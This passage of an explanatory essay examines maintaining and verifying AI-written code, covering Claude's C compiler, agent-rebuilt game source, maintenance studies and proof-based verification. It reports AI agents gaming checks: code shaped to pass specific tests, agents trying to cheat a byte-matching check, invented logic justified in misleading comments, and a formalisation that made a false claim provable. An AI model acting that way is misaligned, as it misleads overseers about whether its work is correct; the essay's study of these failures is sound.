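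Compilers are also an unusually favourable case. Lattner points out that engineers have spent decades giving them clear layers and consistent names, which helps both people and language models. Most software has no standard structure that a newcomer could learn from a textbook.

### An optimization that does nothing

Recognising a part of a program can tempt a reader to assume that it works. One standard optimization, common subexpression elimination, applies to code like this:

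```
x = a * b + c;
y = a * b - d;
```

A compiler with this optimization multiplies `a` by `b` once and uses the result twice. Claude's compiler contains code for the optimization but did not apply it in the few small tests whose machine code Jones examined. In a mailing-list post, *An LLM generated C compiler*, he adds that noticing this takes very different skills from writing the algorithm.

Tests that check only a program's answers can't reveal the fault, because the answers are right with or without it. But someone who suspects the fault can check quickly because, according to Anthropic's page, the compiler has a setting that reports how many changes each optimization made.

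### Parts that the tests shaped

Lattner thinks that several design choices came from trying to pass the tests, where a person would have looked for a general solution. Lattner calls the code generator a "toy" and criticises the optimizer for reading assembly text again when it should use an intermediate representation. (He presumably means the final clean-up, since Anthropic's page lists 15 optimization steps that do use one.)

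Lattner was most worried about system headers, the files that tell a compiler which functions the operating system provides. Claude's compiler appeared to ignore them and hard-code the items its tests needed. The thermometer function that drops readings of 85 may likewise do so only to pass a test. Lattner could spot the shortcut because he knew where a compiler normally gets this information. He concluded that the compiler wouldn't work well on programs outside its test suite, and the project's reported bugs seemed to confirm this.

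By April, Anthropic stated on its page that the compiler relies on the system's own headers. Either the agents had changed this part since Lattner's review, or one of the two descriptions is wrong. Testing the compiler on programs it hasn't been run on before would give better evidence than either description.

The compiler also accepts many programs that it should reject. Jones found that it allowed arithmetic on whole structures (bundles of several values) and two variables with the same name in the same scope. The parser's README contains the sentence "No type checking during parsing", and Jones remarks that "no type checking" would be more accurate. The README's sentence is true, but a reader would naturally assume from it that type checking happens later.

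Jones blames the training data, since most published C code is free of such errors. Another possible explanation is the format of the project's tests. Each test has a C program and the output or exit code it should produce. A program that the compiler should reject never runs, so there is no obvious way to write a test for it in this format.

### Changes that broke working features

Near the end of the two weeks, the agents began to break existing features whenever they added new ones. Carlini added an automatic system that tested each commit and enforced the results more strictly. He still couldn't remove several of the compiler's limitations, because new features and fixes kept breaking other parts. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

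Naur might have said that nobody had a theory of the program. Lattner's review suggests a more specific cause: code written to satisfy particular tests tends to fail when something around it changes. Carlini doesn't report which features broke, so we can't tell from his account what the cause was.

*CCC vs GCC* (2026), a comparison published three days after the announcement, already describes the compiler as having its own assembler and linker. By late April, it used them by default for all four types of processor it supported. It could build PostgreSQL without any of GCC's tools, and the resulting database passed all 237 of its regression tests, which check that old features still work. It had also built more than 150 other projects. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 had written all of the compiler's code.

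Some of the remaining faults would be hard for a user to notice. The compiler runs the same optimizations whether the user asks for none or for the maximum. It also accepts the keyword `_Atomic`, which protects data that several parts of a program use at the same time, but ignores it. A program that relies on this protection would compile without an error or warning and might fail only occasionally.

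### A game that looked finished

Carlini built the compiler to test what the model could do, and nobody had to depend on it. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) gives a fuller account of working with agent-written code over several months. Maurice Heumann and other hobbyists had agents rebuild the source code of a first-person shooter from the finished program. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009. Heumann estimates that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens, which is about 300 times as many as the compiler used.

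In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They worked through about 80% of the game. It started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was "extremely readable", and Heumann took the steady progress as a sign of quality. He then discovered that much of the code was wrong. The agents had used incorrect data types, invented logic, and removed logic they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced simple variables for the game's settings with lookup tables, which made each access many times slower.

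The reviewing agent missed these problems partly because it accepted comments in which other agents justified departing from the original game, and didn't compare the code with the game itself. A person who read only the code and its comments could easily have made the same mistake. Carlini's agents had extensive tests from the start, but Heumann's group had never defined what counted as correct.

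The group therefore added an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents initially tried to cheat the check. By October the code contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% were identical to the original byte for byte. Heumann had by then described the game as fully playable. He put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them.

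### Exact copies of code with unknown purposes

In matching decompilation, people write new source code for a game, compile it with the original compiler and settings, and adjust it until the result is byte-for-byte identical to the original game. They can't simply reverse the compilation, because compiling a program discards its comments and most of its names. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this work suits AI agents because they get a clear pass or fail and can keep trying for hours without a person to grade them. Volunteers had also put five or six years of work into many of the games that agents finished in 2026.

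The programmer Chris Lewis spent almost two years on Snowboard Kids 2, a racing game for the Nintendo 64. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, gives an example of a function that he could match without understanding it. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
void func_800B0858(short *arg0) {
    func_80057564(*arg0 < 4 ? 4 : *arg0);
}
```

The function passes on the number or 4, whichever is larger. Lewis wanted to know why the minimum was 4. The number could stand for a sound, a menu item or a level. Someone could rename the function `play_sound` or `load_level`, and the game would still match perfectly, because the names don't survive compilation. The comparison gives very strong evidence of what the code does but can't detect a misleading name.

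In the compiler, by contrast, Jones could tell exactly what the common subexpression optimization was for from its name, but he had to run tests to find out that it did nothing.

A match doesn't guarantee readable code. Lewis notes that someone could paste the original assembly into a C file and get a perfect score without explaining anything. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, he describes leaving Claude to work for more than eight hours at a time and making more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months. But the code was often rough, and he thought "byte-perfect but ugly matches" were hardly more useful than assembly to people who want to understand or modify a game. He expected people to spend more of their time cleaning up and documenting what the AI had written.

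The matching soon became much faster. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis feared that the project had stalled for good at about 75%. When he announced in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that every function matched, many still had automatically generated names. He later finished the first game in the series in 84 days, according to his blog.

Until October, hobbyists followed the progress of such projects on decomp.dev, which displayed the percentage of each game that matched. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the site's administrator closed it because AI had broken the community side of the work. The administrator, whom GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* names as Luke Street, accepted that AI could speed up decompilation considerably if people guided it and reviewed the code, but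 complained that the percentage had become part of "a hollow numbers game". A rising score used to be probable evidence that somebody was learning how the game worked, because every fraction of a percent took people hours of work, but an agent can now raise the score without anyone learning anything.

People can still learn what a function is for by experimenting with the game. They could change the 4 to a 5 and see what happens, or use a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows what it is doing. Lewis used one to learn how Snowboard Kids 2 loads one of its levels. People can also discover things in the rebuilt code that players never knew. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes work on a 2001 Game Boy Advance game, about half of which Claude Code helped to match. The work uncovered a hidden joke or feature that nobody had found in 25 years.

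AI models are also getting better at this kind of investigation. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the challenges in SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, on the first attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 55.9%.

The compiler's readers could compare it with textbooks and GCC, and people who rebuild a game can compare their code with the original. A company that has agents write a new program for its own business may have no familiar design or original to check against. Its engineers would have to rely much more on the agents' notes, but somebody has to check those notes too, as the compiler's documentation and the comments in Heumann's game show.

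## Experiments on maintaining code that AI helped to write

The engineers who reviewed Claude's C compiler had spent years on compilers. Most people who routinely change programs they didn't write are less well prepared. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis by Boehm that puts maintenance at about 70% of the cost of software. If AI halved the other 30%, a rise of about a fifth in maintenance costs would cancel the saving.

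### Echoes of AI: handing the code to someone else

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI makes maintenance harder by having one group of developers write code and another group change it. The 151 people who completed a task, 95% of them professional developers, worked on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,000 lines that searches recipes. The team had deliberately made it mediocre, with incomplete tests and one planted bug. Participants played consultants taking over from a firm that had disappointed the client.

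In the first phase, developers added a filter for the total time a recipe takes. They submitted 39 valid solutions written with an AI assistant, most often GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and 37 written without one. In the second phase, 75 other developers each inherited one of these solutions and added a filter for the cost per serving. They were not allowed to use AI. They were randomly assigned code written with AI (40 people) or without it (35).

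AI clearly saved time in the first phase, where the median developer with an assistant finished 30.7% sooner. The estimated saving for habitual AI users was 56% to 60%. The team had assigned people to use AI partly because they liked working with it, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

The second phase, a randomized trial, found no significant difference on any of its four measures. CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains known problems, such as a method with too many branches. Test coverage is the share of lines that the tests run.

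| Second developer's result | Inherited code written with AI | Inherited code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| Average CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Self-rated productivity, 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

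AI-assisted code took 37 minutes less to change on average, but the data are also compatible with it taking 38 minutes longer. That 22% increase would be roughly enough to cancel the saving calculated above. The team wanted 128 people for the second phase but had 75, which gave it a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

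A second, Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior assumptions, was no more decisive. It gave a 76% probability that code from a habitual AI user saves the next developer time, but this fell below 40% when the team started from pessimistic assumptions.

The analysis did find one small benefit, which was that final CodeHealth was about 0.10 points higher (0.02 to 0.19) where a habitual AI user had written the first part. The first developer's skill in Java made a larger difference, 0.16 points. The paper discloses that CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, which employs Borg.

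The two groups also had different problems despite their similar scores. Of the developers who inherited AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complicated method worse, compared with 31% of the other group. Typically, the first developer had written a single search method with one condition for the name and another for the time, and the second developer added a third for the cost. But those who inherited AI-assisted code also removed such problems more often (20% against 9%).

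### What the trial can show about agents

Borg and colleagues collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025, before coding agents were common. Some participants let the AI do most of the writing, and one "felt more like a product manager than a programmer", but the team saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. Every solution had a human author who had followed the work to some extent, so the trial compares two ways for a person to write code. It doesn't cover code from a long autonomous run, which may have been written without anyone following the work.

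The amount of code was also small. The median solution written with AI added 123 lines, compared with 166 for the median solution written without it. The compiler's 100,000 lines are about 800 times the median with AI. One participant's AI produced 10,788 new lines, but most of these were comments, tests and a large styling library.

Some participants spent only a small part of their time changing the inherited code. One reported 90 minutes of work but thought the code changes had taken less than five. The rest of such a task is setting up the software, reading the instructions and remembering how Java works. If worse code had doubled those five minutes, the total would have risen by only about 6%.

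The second task was also very similar to the first, so someone who had just read the time filter could copy its pattern to make a cost filter. The newcomers in Naur's compiler example failed at something harder, seeing how an unfamiliar requirement fitted the existing design.

The trial is therefore good evidence against the fear that professionals who use an AI assistant on a small program leave code that is much harder for the next person to maintain. It provides little evidence about programs that nobody has read.

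### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger body of code over a longer period, following 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program.

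By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The pull requests had also grown larger, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. He et al. attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI and can't tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

To see whether quality suffered, they looked at reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If AI had added a lot of code that soon had to be removed, this share should have risen.

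Over the same period, however, people looked at less of the code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. A revert requires somebody to notice a flaw and decide to undo the change, so we can think of the rate as a product:

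$$\text{revert rate} = \text{share with flaws} \times \text{share of those noticed} \times \text{share of those undone}$$

Suppose 4% of changes have a serious flaw, people notice half of these flaws, and they revert every flawed change they notice. The revert rate is then 2%. If flaws rise to 6% but people notice only a third of them, the rate is still 2%. The company's flat revert rate is therefore as consistent with an increase in flaws that people miss as it is with the code being fine.

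Bug fixes are another possible sign. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, while all pull requests had grown 1.8-fold. Developers may have finally had time for old bugs, or they may have been repairing new AI-written code. The researchers didn't have the company's bug reports, which could have settled this. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, but this check misses repairs by anyone else. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but that defects or harder maintenance could have escaped their measures.

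*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI and found that human reviewers were commenting less on code changes. By June 2026, they wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes with traceable AI use as they had on changes in early 2024. The figure was 46% for changes without traceable AI use, so reviewers seem to be reading human code less closely too.

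### How long agent-written lines survive

Other researchers measure how long a line of code stays in a program before it is changed or deleted. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source repositories and found that agents' code was not modified sooner than human code. By the end of 2025, at least five months after each line was added, later changes had affected 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of human lines, with each pull request weighted equally.

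Rahman and colleagues then tested how much the answer from their study depended on their methods by running 88 versions of the analysis on the same repositories. In nearly every version, code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code. At any given time, a Copilot line was about a third less likely to change than a human line in the same repository.

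For Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks by itself, the result depended on the method of analysis. In comparisons across repositories, its code changed sooner in 15 of 22 versions of the analysis if every line counted as independent evidence. But one reformatting commit can alter a thousand lines, and those changes are closer to one event than to a thousand. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for this, only three versions still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. Within the same repositories they found no difference, but only 31 repositories contained both kinds of code, so they could have detected only a difference of roughly threefold or more. The evidence is weakest for Devin, which is the closest thing in these data to an autonomous run.

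This helps explain why published studies disagree. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Xia and Miller, which found that agents' code disappears at about the same rate as human code but that developers correct defects in it about 49% more often. Another study, by Takerngsaksiri and others, found that the odds of needing a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans'. In Rahman and colleagues' own data, about one in four changes repaired a defect, whether an agent or a human had written the code. When they imitated Xia and Miller's design, agents' code received fewer corrections than human code if they used keywords to identify bug fixes and more if they used a language model, but neither difference was statistically significant.

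Survival, like a low revert rate, is ambiguous. People leave lines alone because they work, because nobody uses them, or because nobody dares to touch them. *Will It Survive?* found that a file's size and recent activity predict changes to agents' code better than the text of the code does, so survival partly reflects how often that part of the program changes.

The greenhouse function that drops readings of 85 would do well on all these measures. Nobody has reverted it, and its lines have survived. A developer could connect a second thermometer to it in minutes, even one that reports in Fahrenheit, but the function would then drop valid readings, because 85°F is a normal temperature on a warm afternoon. Asking the developer what 85 means would expose the problem at once, but none of these measures includes questions to the developer.

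### What developers understood afterwards

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior developers build two small features with Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Straight afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI that tested their understanding of the ideas they had just used.

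Participants who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a maintainer needs most when something breaks. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write all the code; they took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others also let it write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result; they took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Anthropic, which published a summary of the study, cautions that these patterns don't establish cause and effect, and this comparison covers only six people, who chose their own approach. Still, it suggests that people who delegate the writing can recover a lot of understanding by asking questions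 soon afterwards, at least for a program this small.

The quiz tested whether people had learned the library, not whether they understood why a particular program was built the way it was. They also took it within minutes of finishing the coding task. Someone who opens an agent's work after a month would probably do worse, though people also forget code they wrote by hand.

### Agents that extend their own code

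Long runs add another difficulty, because the agent has to build on its own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures this with 36 programming problems split into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent gets new requirements and must extend its existing code. The benchmark leaves the internal design to the agent, so a poor early choice can cause problems in later stages.

None of the 15 agents solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best passed 14.8% of the stages. In 77% of the runs, complexity became more concentrated in a few parts of the code, and in 75.5% the code became more repetitive or padded. Human-written code in 473 open-source Python projects also got worse over time, but less often and by smaller amounts. Instructions to write clean code reduced these flaws at the start by up to a third, but the code then got worse just as fast.

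The benchmark dates from March 2026, and newer models would presumably pass more stages. But their code might not be easier to extend, because an agent can pass a stage while making the program worse. The results also don't show how much the decay would have slowed down a person who took over the code, which is what Borg and colleagues measured.

### Whether the harm comes later

Several independent results support the view that inherited AI code is no harder to maintain. The randomized trial showed no penalty, reverts stayed flat while output doubled, and lines written by agents lasted about as long as those written by humans. Borg and colleagues suggest that this is because AI assistants tend to produce standard constructions, which are easier for a stranger to read. Lattner's experience with the C compiler fits this explanation, since he recognised most of its design from textbooks and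 older compilers.

The opposing view is that these studies stopped too early. For nearly all the code in them, someone who had written, supervised or approved it was available. The company that doubled its output had some code from 2012, and many of its developers had worked there before AI wrote much code. Comprehension debt can grow for a long time at such a company before it causes problems. An earlier study of 806 GitHub projects, also led by He, found that teams that adopted the AI editor Cursor became much faster, but their code also became more complex and triggered more automated warnings.

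The harm could also stay hidden as long as the AI keeps helping. Participants in Shen and Tamkin's study finished their tasks without trouble, and the gap appeared only in the quiz, which they took without the assistant. A company might lose its assistant because of an outage, a security rule or the price. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Borg and colleagues recommend that developers keep practising without AI, as pilots sometimes land by hand to stay in training.

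Both sides could be right, because the first small change to a program can be easy even if the tenth is hard. There is less evidence for later harm so far, because none of these studies followed a program until people had to maintain it without AI.

### Better AI as the maintainer

People who expect AI to do the maintenance can object that these experiments tested the wrong kind of maintainer. Borg and colleagues banned AI in their second phase, and they acknowledge that developers who inherit code may soon routinely use AI. A future model could read the whole program in minutes, explain it, and rewrite the parts that an older model did badly. It would then matter much less how hard the code is for a person to maintain without AI.

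Some evidence supports this. In Build-and-Find, agents could often recover a design choice from code alone. In *Echoes of AI*, only one of the 25 comments about trouble setting up the project came from a participant with an AI assistant. Several experienced developers said AI had helped them with a language they hardly knew.

So far, though, people have been responsible for most of the work. Rahman and colleagues found that human developers made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code, or 83.7% if commits naming an AI as co-author count as the AI's work. Developers may have used AI in many of the remaining commits without saying so. All the original code dates from August 2025 or earlier, so the human share has probably fallen since. A study by He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which could be chance.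 If old code stays harder for AI, today's new code may also become harder for AI as the code ages.

Better models also can't recover information that nobody recorded. If the log is gone, even a very good model may only be able to guess why the thermometer function drops 85. A human maintainer would have the same problem, which is a reason to keep records whoever does the maintenance.

### An experiment on long autonomous runs

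A direct test would keep the handover from *Echoes of AI* but change almost everything else. Agents would build programs of perhaps 50,000 lines in runs lasting several days, without anyone following the steps. Human teams would build programs to the same specifications. Other developers, who had seen neither the code nor the runs, would be randomly assigned to take over these programs. Half of these developers would have current AI tools and half would have none, which would show how much of any harm AI can repair.

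Each maintainer would make a series of changes over several weeks. Some should be routine, and at least one, like the switch to Fahrenheit, should conflict with an assumption buried in the code. Before each change, maintainers would predict what it might break and say how sure they were. Hidden tests would then show what actually broke. People who gave up would count as failures, because comparing only people who finish can miss code so bad that others abandon it. In the second phase of *Echoes of AI*, only 75 of the 225 people assigned submitted a valid solution.

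The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people. For a medium difference of 0.5, that is 64 per group, or 128 in all, which is the number Borg and colleagues had aimed for. But if several people inherit the same program, their results will resemble one another. With *m* people per program and a correlation of ρ between their results, the total has to grow by a factor of

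$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With four people per program and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so the experiment needs about 205 maintainers and 52 programs. Comparing the effect of AI tools between the two kinds of program would require an even larger experiment. If each of the 26 agent-built programs cost about $20,000, as the compiler did, together they would cost around half a million dollars. The human-built ones would probably cost far more.

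A cheaper version could leave out the human teams. Every maintainer would inherit an agent's program and be randomly assigned to receive the code alone, the code with its execution log, or the code with a decision record. This would show whether keeping those records helps the people who inherit the code, but not whether agents' code is harder to maintain than human code. A company that already relies on agents may need to know the former more urgently.

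## Proving properties of code instead of reading it: 123 verified libraries

Developers who inherit a program could skip reading much of its code if someone had proved that it behaves as they need. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds verification tools, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Other programs use these libraries for jobs such as reading a file format or compressing data. The proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which would take a full-time reader about 250 years at ten seconds a line.

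### How a test became a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem took their specifications from fuzz tests, small programs that send random data to a library again and again to see whether it crashes. Developers had already written such tests for Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned each test into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and its test into one file of machine instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that stop the program if it uses memory it shouldn't.
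2. A tool combines this file with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement to prove. In essence, the statement is that the test always passes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.
4. Rocq's kernel checks every step.

In the model, a running program is a series of states. Each state is the contents of memory and the processor's registers, and each instruction is a rule that turns one state into the next. For example, an instruction that adds 1 to a register changes that register and moves the processor on to the next instruction. Because the theorem is about machine instructions, a compiler that silently mistranslates the source code can't invalidate it.

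The theorems cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all. A proof can cover them all at once using an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and stays true after every step. For example, if a program starts reading at position 0 and no step can move it past the end of the data, it will never go past the end, however long the data are.

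People don't need to read the proofs, which are typically about 600,000 lines long for each test. But they do have to trust the test, the theorem's statement, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq, and the computer it runs on. As with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Rocq's kernel can't check whether the statement is the one people wanted.

### Bugs and patches

If a test sometimes fails, Claude can't prove that it always passes, so Claude's proof attempts exposed hundreds of bugs. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. When Claude found a bug, it changed the library, and the tool generated a new statement for Claude to prove.

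This gives an agent an easy way to cheat, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch.

A patch can also do harm even if the agent doesn't cheat. The greenhouse thermometer function crashes if every reading is 85. An agent could fix this by returning 0 when no readings remain. It could then prove that the function never crashes, but the greenhouse owner would see a freezing temperature on any day when the sensor sent only its power-up value.

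Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that such side effects are a problem. They had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities under various conditions. Few patches closed every known way to exploit the fault without wrongly changing what the program did. A proof that the patched program doesn't crash would miss many of these changes, so somebody still has to read the patches.

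### The conditions in one theorem

cJSON is a C library of about 4,000 lines that reads and writes JSON, a common text format for data. It is one of 32 libraries whose proofs are public. In words, its theorem is that the test program for cJSON, running as a single thread on the modelled RISC-V computer, ends normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the model gives each program a fixed amount of memory. Every condition leaves something unproved:

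| Condition | What remains unproved |
|---|---|
| The program is the existing test, which uses the library in one particular way | Other functions, and the same functions in a different order |
| The input is smaller than 64 megabytes | Larger inputs, unless someone raises the limit and repeats the proof |
| The failure is a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion | Wrong answers that no assertion checks for |
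| The program has a single thread | Faults that occur when two threads use the library at once |
| The program is one self-contained RISC-V file | The same source code compiled for another processor |
| Linux and the processor behave as the model allows | Faults in real hardware, and anything else outside the model |

Someone who runs this exact program on a computer that matches the model can safely give it any file below the limit, including one that an attacker designed to crash it. This protection is valuable because attackers often use memory errors to steal data or take control of a computer. But the theorem would still hold if cJSON read a price of 10.50 as 1,050. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs, which violate the unwritten rules for how software should work, rarely cause failures that automated tools detect.

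Most people who use cJSON don't have a RISC-V computer, and for them the theorem is only strong evidence. Proofs for other processors are on the way. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete Linux program for x86, which is much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model.

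The condition about the test is the most restrictive. cJSON's test uses only 6.5% of the functions the library offers to other programs, and the average for the 29 libraries Lim and colleagues examined is 22.1%. These figures probably understate how much code the proofs cover, because they count only the functions named in the test, which may call others.

Even a function that the test does use can contain a bug. Lim and colleagues give an invented example of a library that reads data in pieces. It should never read more than what remains, but by mistake it limits each request to the total size:

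```
open 64 bytes of data
read 40 bytes     -> position is now 40, and 24 bytes remain
read 40 bytes     -> goes 16 bytes past the end
```

The library's test reads only once, so the theorem is true even though the bug remains. Any ordinary program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

To close this gap, Lim and colleagues had agents write broader tests, which can make any permitted series of calls. These tests use 89.3% of the available functions on average, and the team found some new bugs by running them. Proving that the tests always pass will be harder, because a proof has to cover arbitrarily long series of calls. The team has published the tests as a challenge for others.

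### Comparison with seL4

Before AI, verification on this scale took too much work for nearly everyone. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. It has about 8,700 lines of C, so verification took four to five working hours per line. Claude's proofs for all 123 libraries took a few weeks.

But the seL4 proof establishes much more. As Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec*, it shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. Showing only that certain tests never crash would have taken much less effort, so the two costs aren't directly comparable.

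A closer match is the verification of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify its kernel in 102 days, with about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The team traced which definitions give the main theorem its meaning, because people have to trust those definitions. The project also contains 165,505 lines of design notes, which nobody needs to read to rely on the theorem.

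### Reading the specification instead of the program

The strongest argument for this approach is that people need to understand only a short specification, however long the program is. Here is a full specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers:

```
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

The part before `∧` ("and") means that no number in the output is larger than a later one. The part after it means that the output is a rearrangement of the input. These two requirements would be the same whether an agent wrote a sorting program of 20 lines or a very fast one of 5,000.

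Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer code proved this way to handwritten code. It doesn't matter if the AI's first attempts at a proof are nonsense, because the proof checker rejects them and the AI tries again. Rajashree Agrawal, a co-founder of Theorem, told VentureBeat (*Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*) that the aim is to let everyone oversee an AI as capable as Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Few people could review such an AI's code line by line.

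Some useful specifications fit into one sentence. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a blockchain with complicated rules about how much of its balance an account may spend. The main property the developers proved is that every accepted transaction will be able to pay its fees when the network carries it out. A user can understand this without knowing the rules. The proof is about a model of the system and took four person-weeks in July 2025, when agents were much less helpful.

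There is also some evidence that verified code from an autonomous run holds up under testing. Ten agents built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved much of it correct in Lean. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the proofs so that Claude wouldn't know about them and had it attack the program for a weekend. In more than 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code.

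It did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. The part of lean-zip that reads archives had no theorems, and a tiny file labeled as containing an enormous amount of data could crash it. The other bug was in the software that runs every Lean program. When a program requested nearly $2^{64}$ bytes of memory, the software added 24 bytes for its own use. The total exceeded the largest number it could store and wrapped around to a very small one, so the program got far less memory than it had requested.

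### Bad programs that satisfy a specification

A short specification is easy to read, but it can also be easy to get wrong. Suppose a shop wants to sort three payments of 30, 10 and 30. Its first specification requires only ascending order, and the shop adds a requirement each time someone finds a bad program that satisfies it:

| Requirement | Bad program that meets all requirements so far | Output |
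|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Always returns an empty list | none |
| It has as many items as the input | Returns that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains the same values, ignoring repeats | Removes repeats, sorts the rest, and repeats the smallest value to restore the length | 10, 10, 30 |
| It contains each value as often as the input does | No program can return a wrong list | 10, 30, 30 |

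The third program is the most dangerous. It correctly sorts any list without repeats, so it would pass many tests, but here it turns a payment of 30 into one of 10. Rocq or Lean would accept a proof that it meets the first three requirements.

The final specification determines the output completely, but a program can meet it and still be useless or harmful. A program that tries every order until it finds the right one might need 77 years for 20 payments, even at a billion attempts per second. Another could send the payments to a stranger and then return the correct list. To exclude these programs, the specification would also have to limit how long a program runs and what else it does.

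Published theorems can have similar gaps. One of the main theorems about lean-zip is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. A "compressor" that leaves the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem rules out lost data, which is what most users worry about, but doesn't guarantee smaller files.

### When AI drafts the specification

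In Anthropic's project, people had written the tests, and a program turned them into statements to prove. This kept the AI from weakening a statement to make it easier to prove, but limited the proofs to what the tests covered. Proving broader properties requires new specifications, which AI is increasingly likely to draft.

Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, describe how this can fail. Researchers gave an AI system a deliberately wrong step in a calculation, that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The AI's formal version required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

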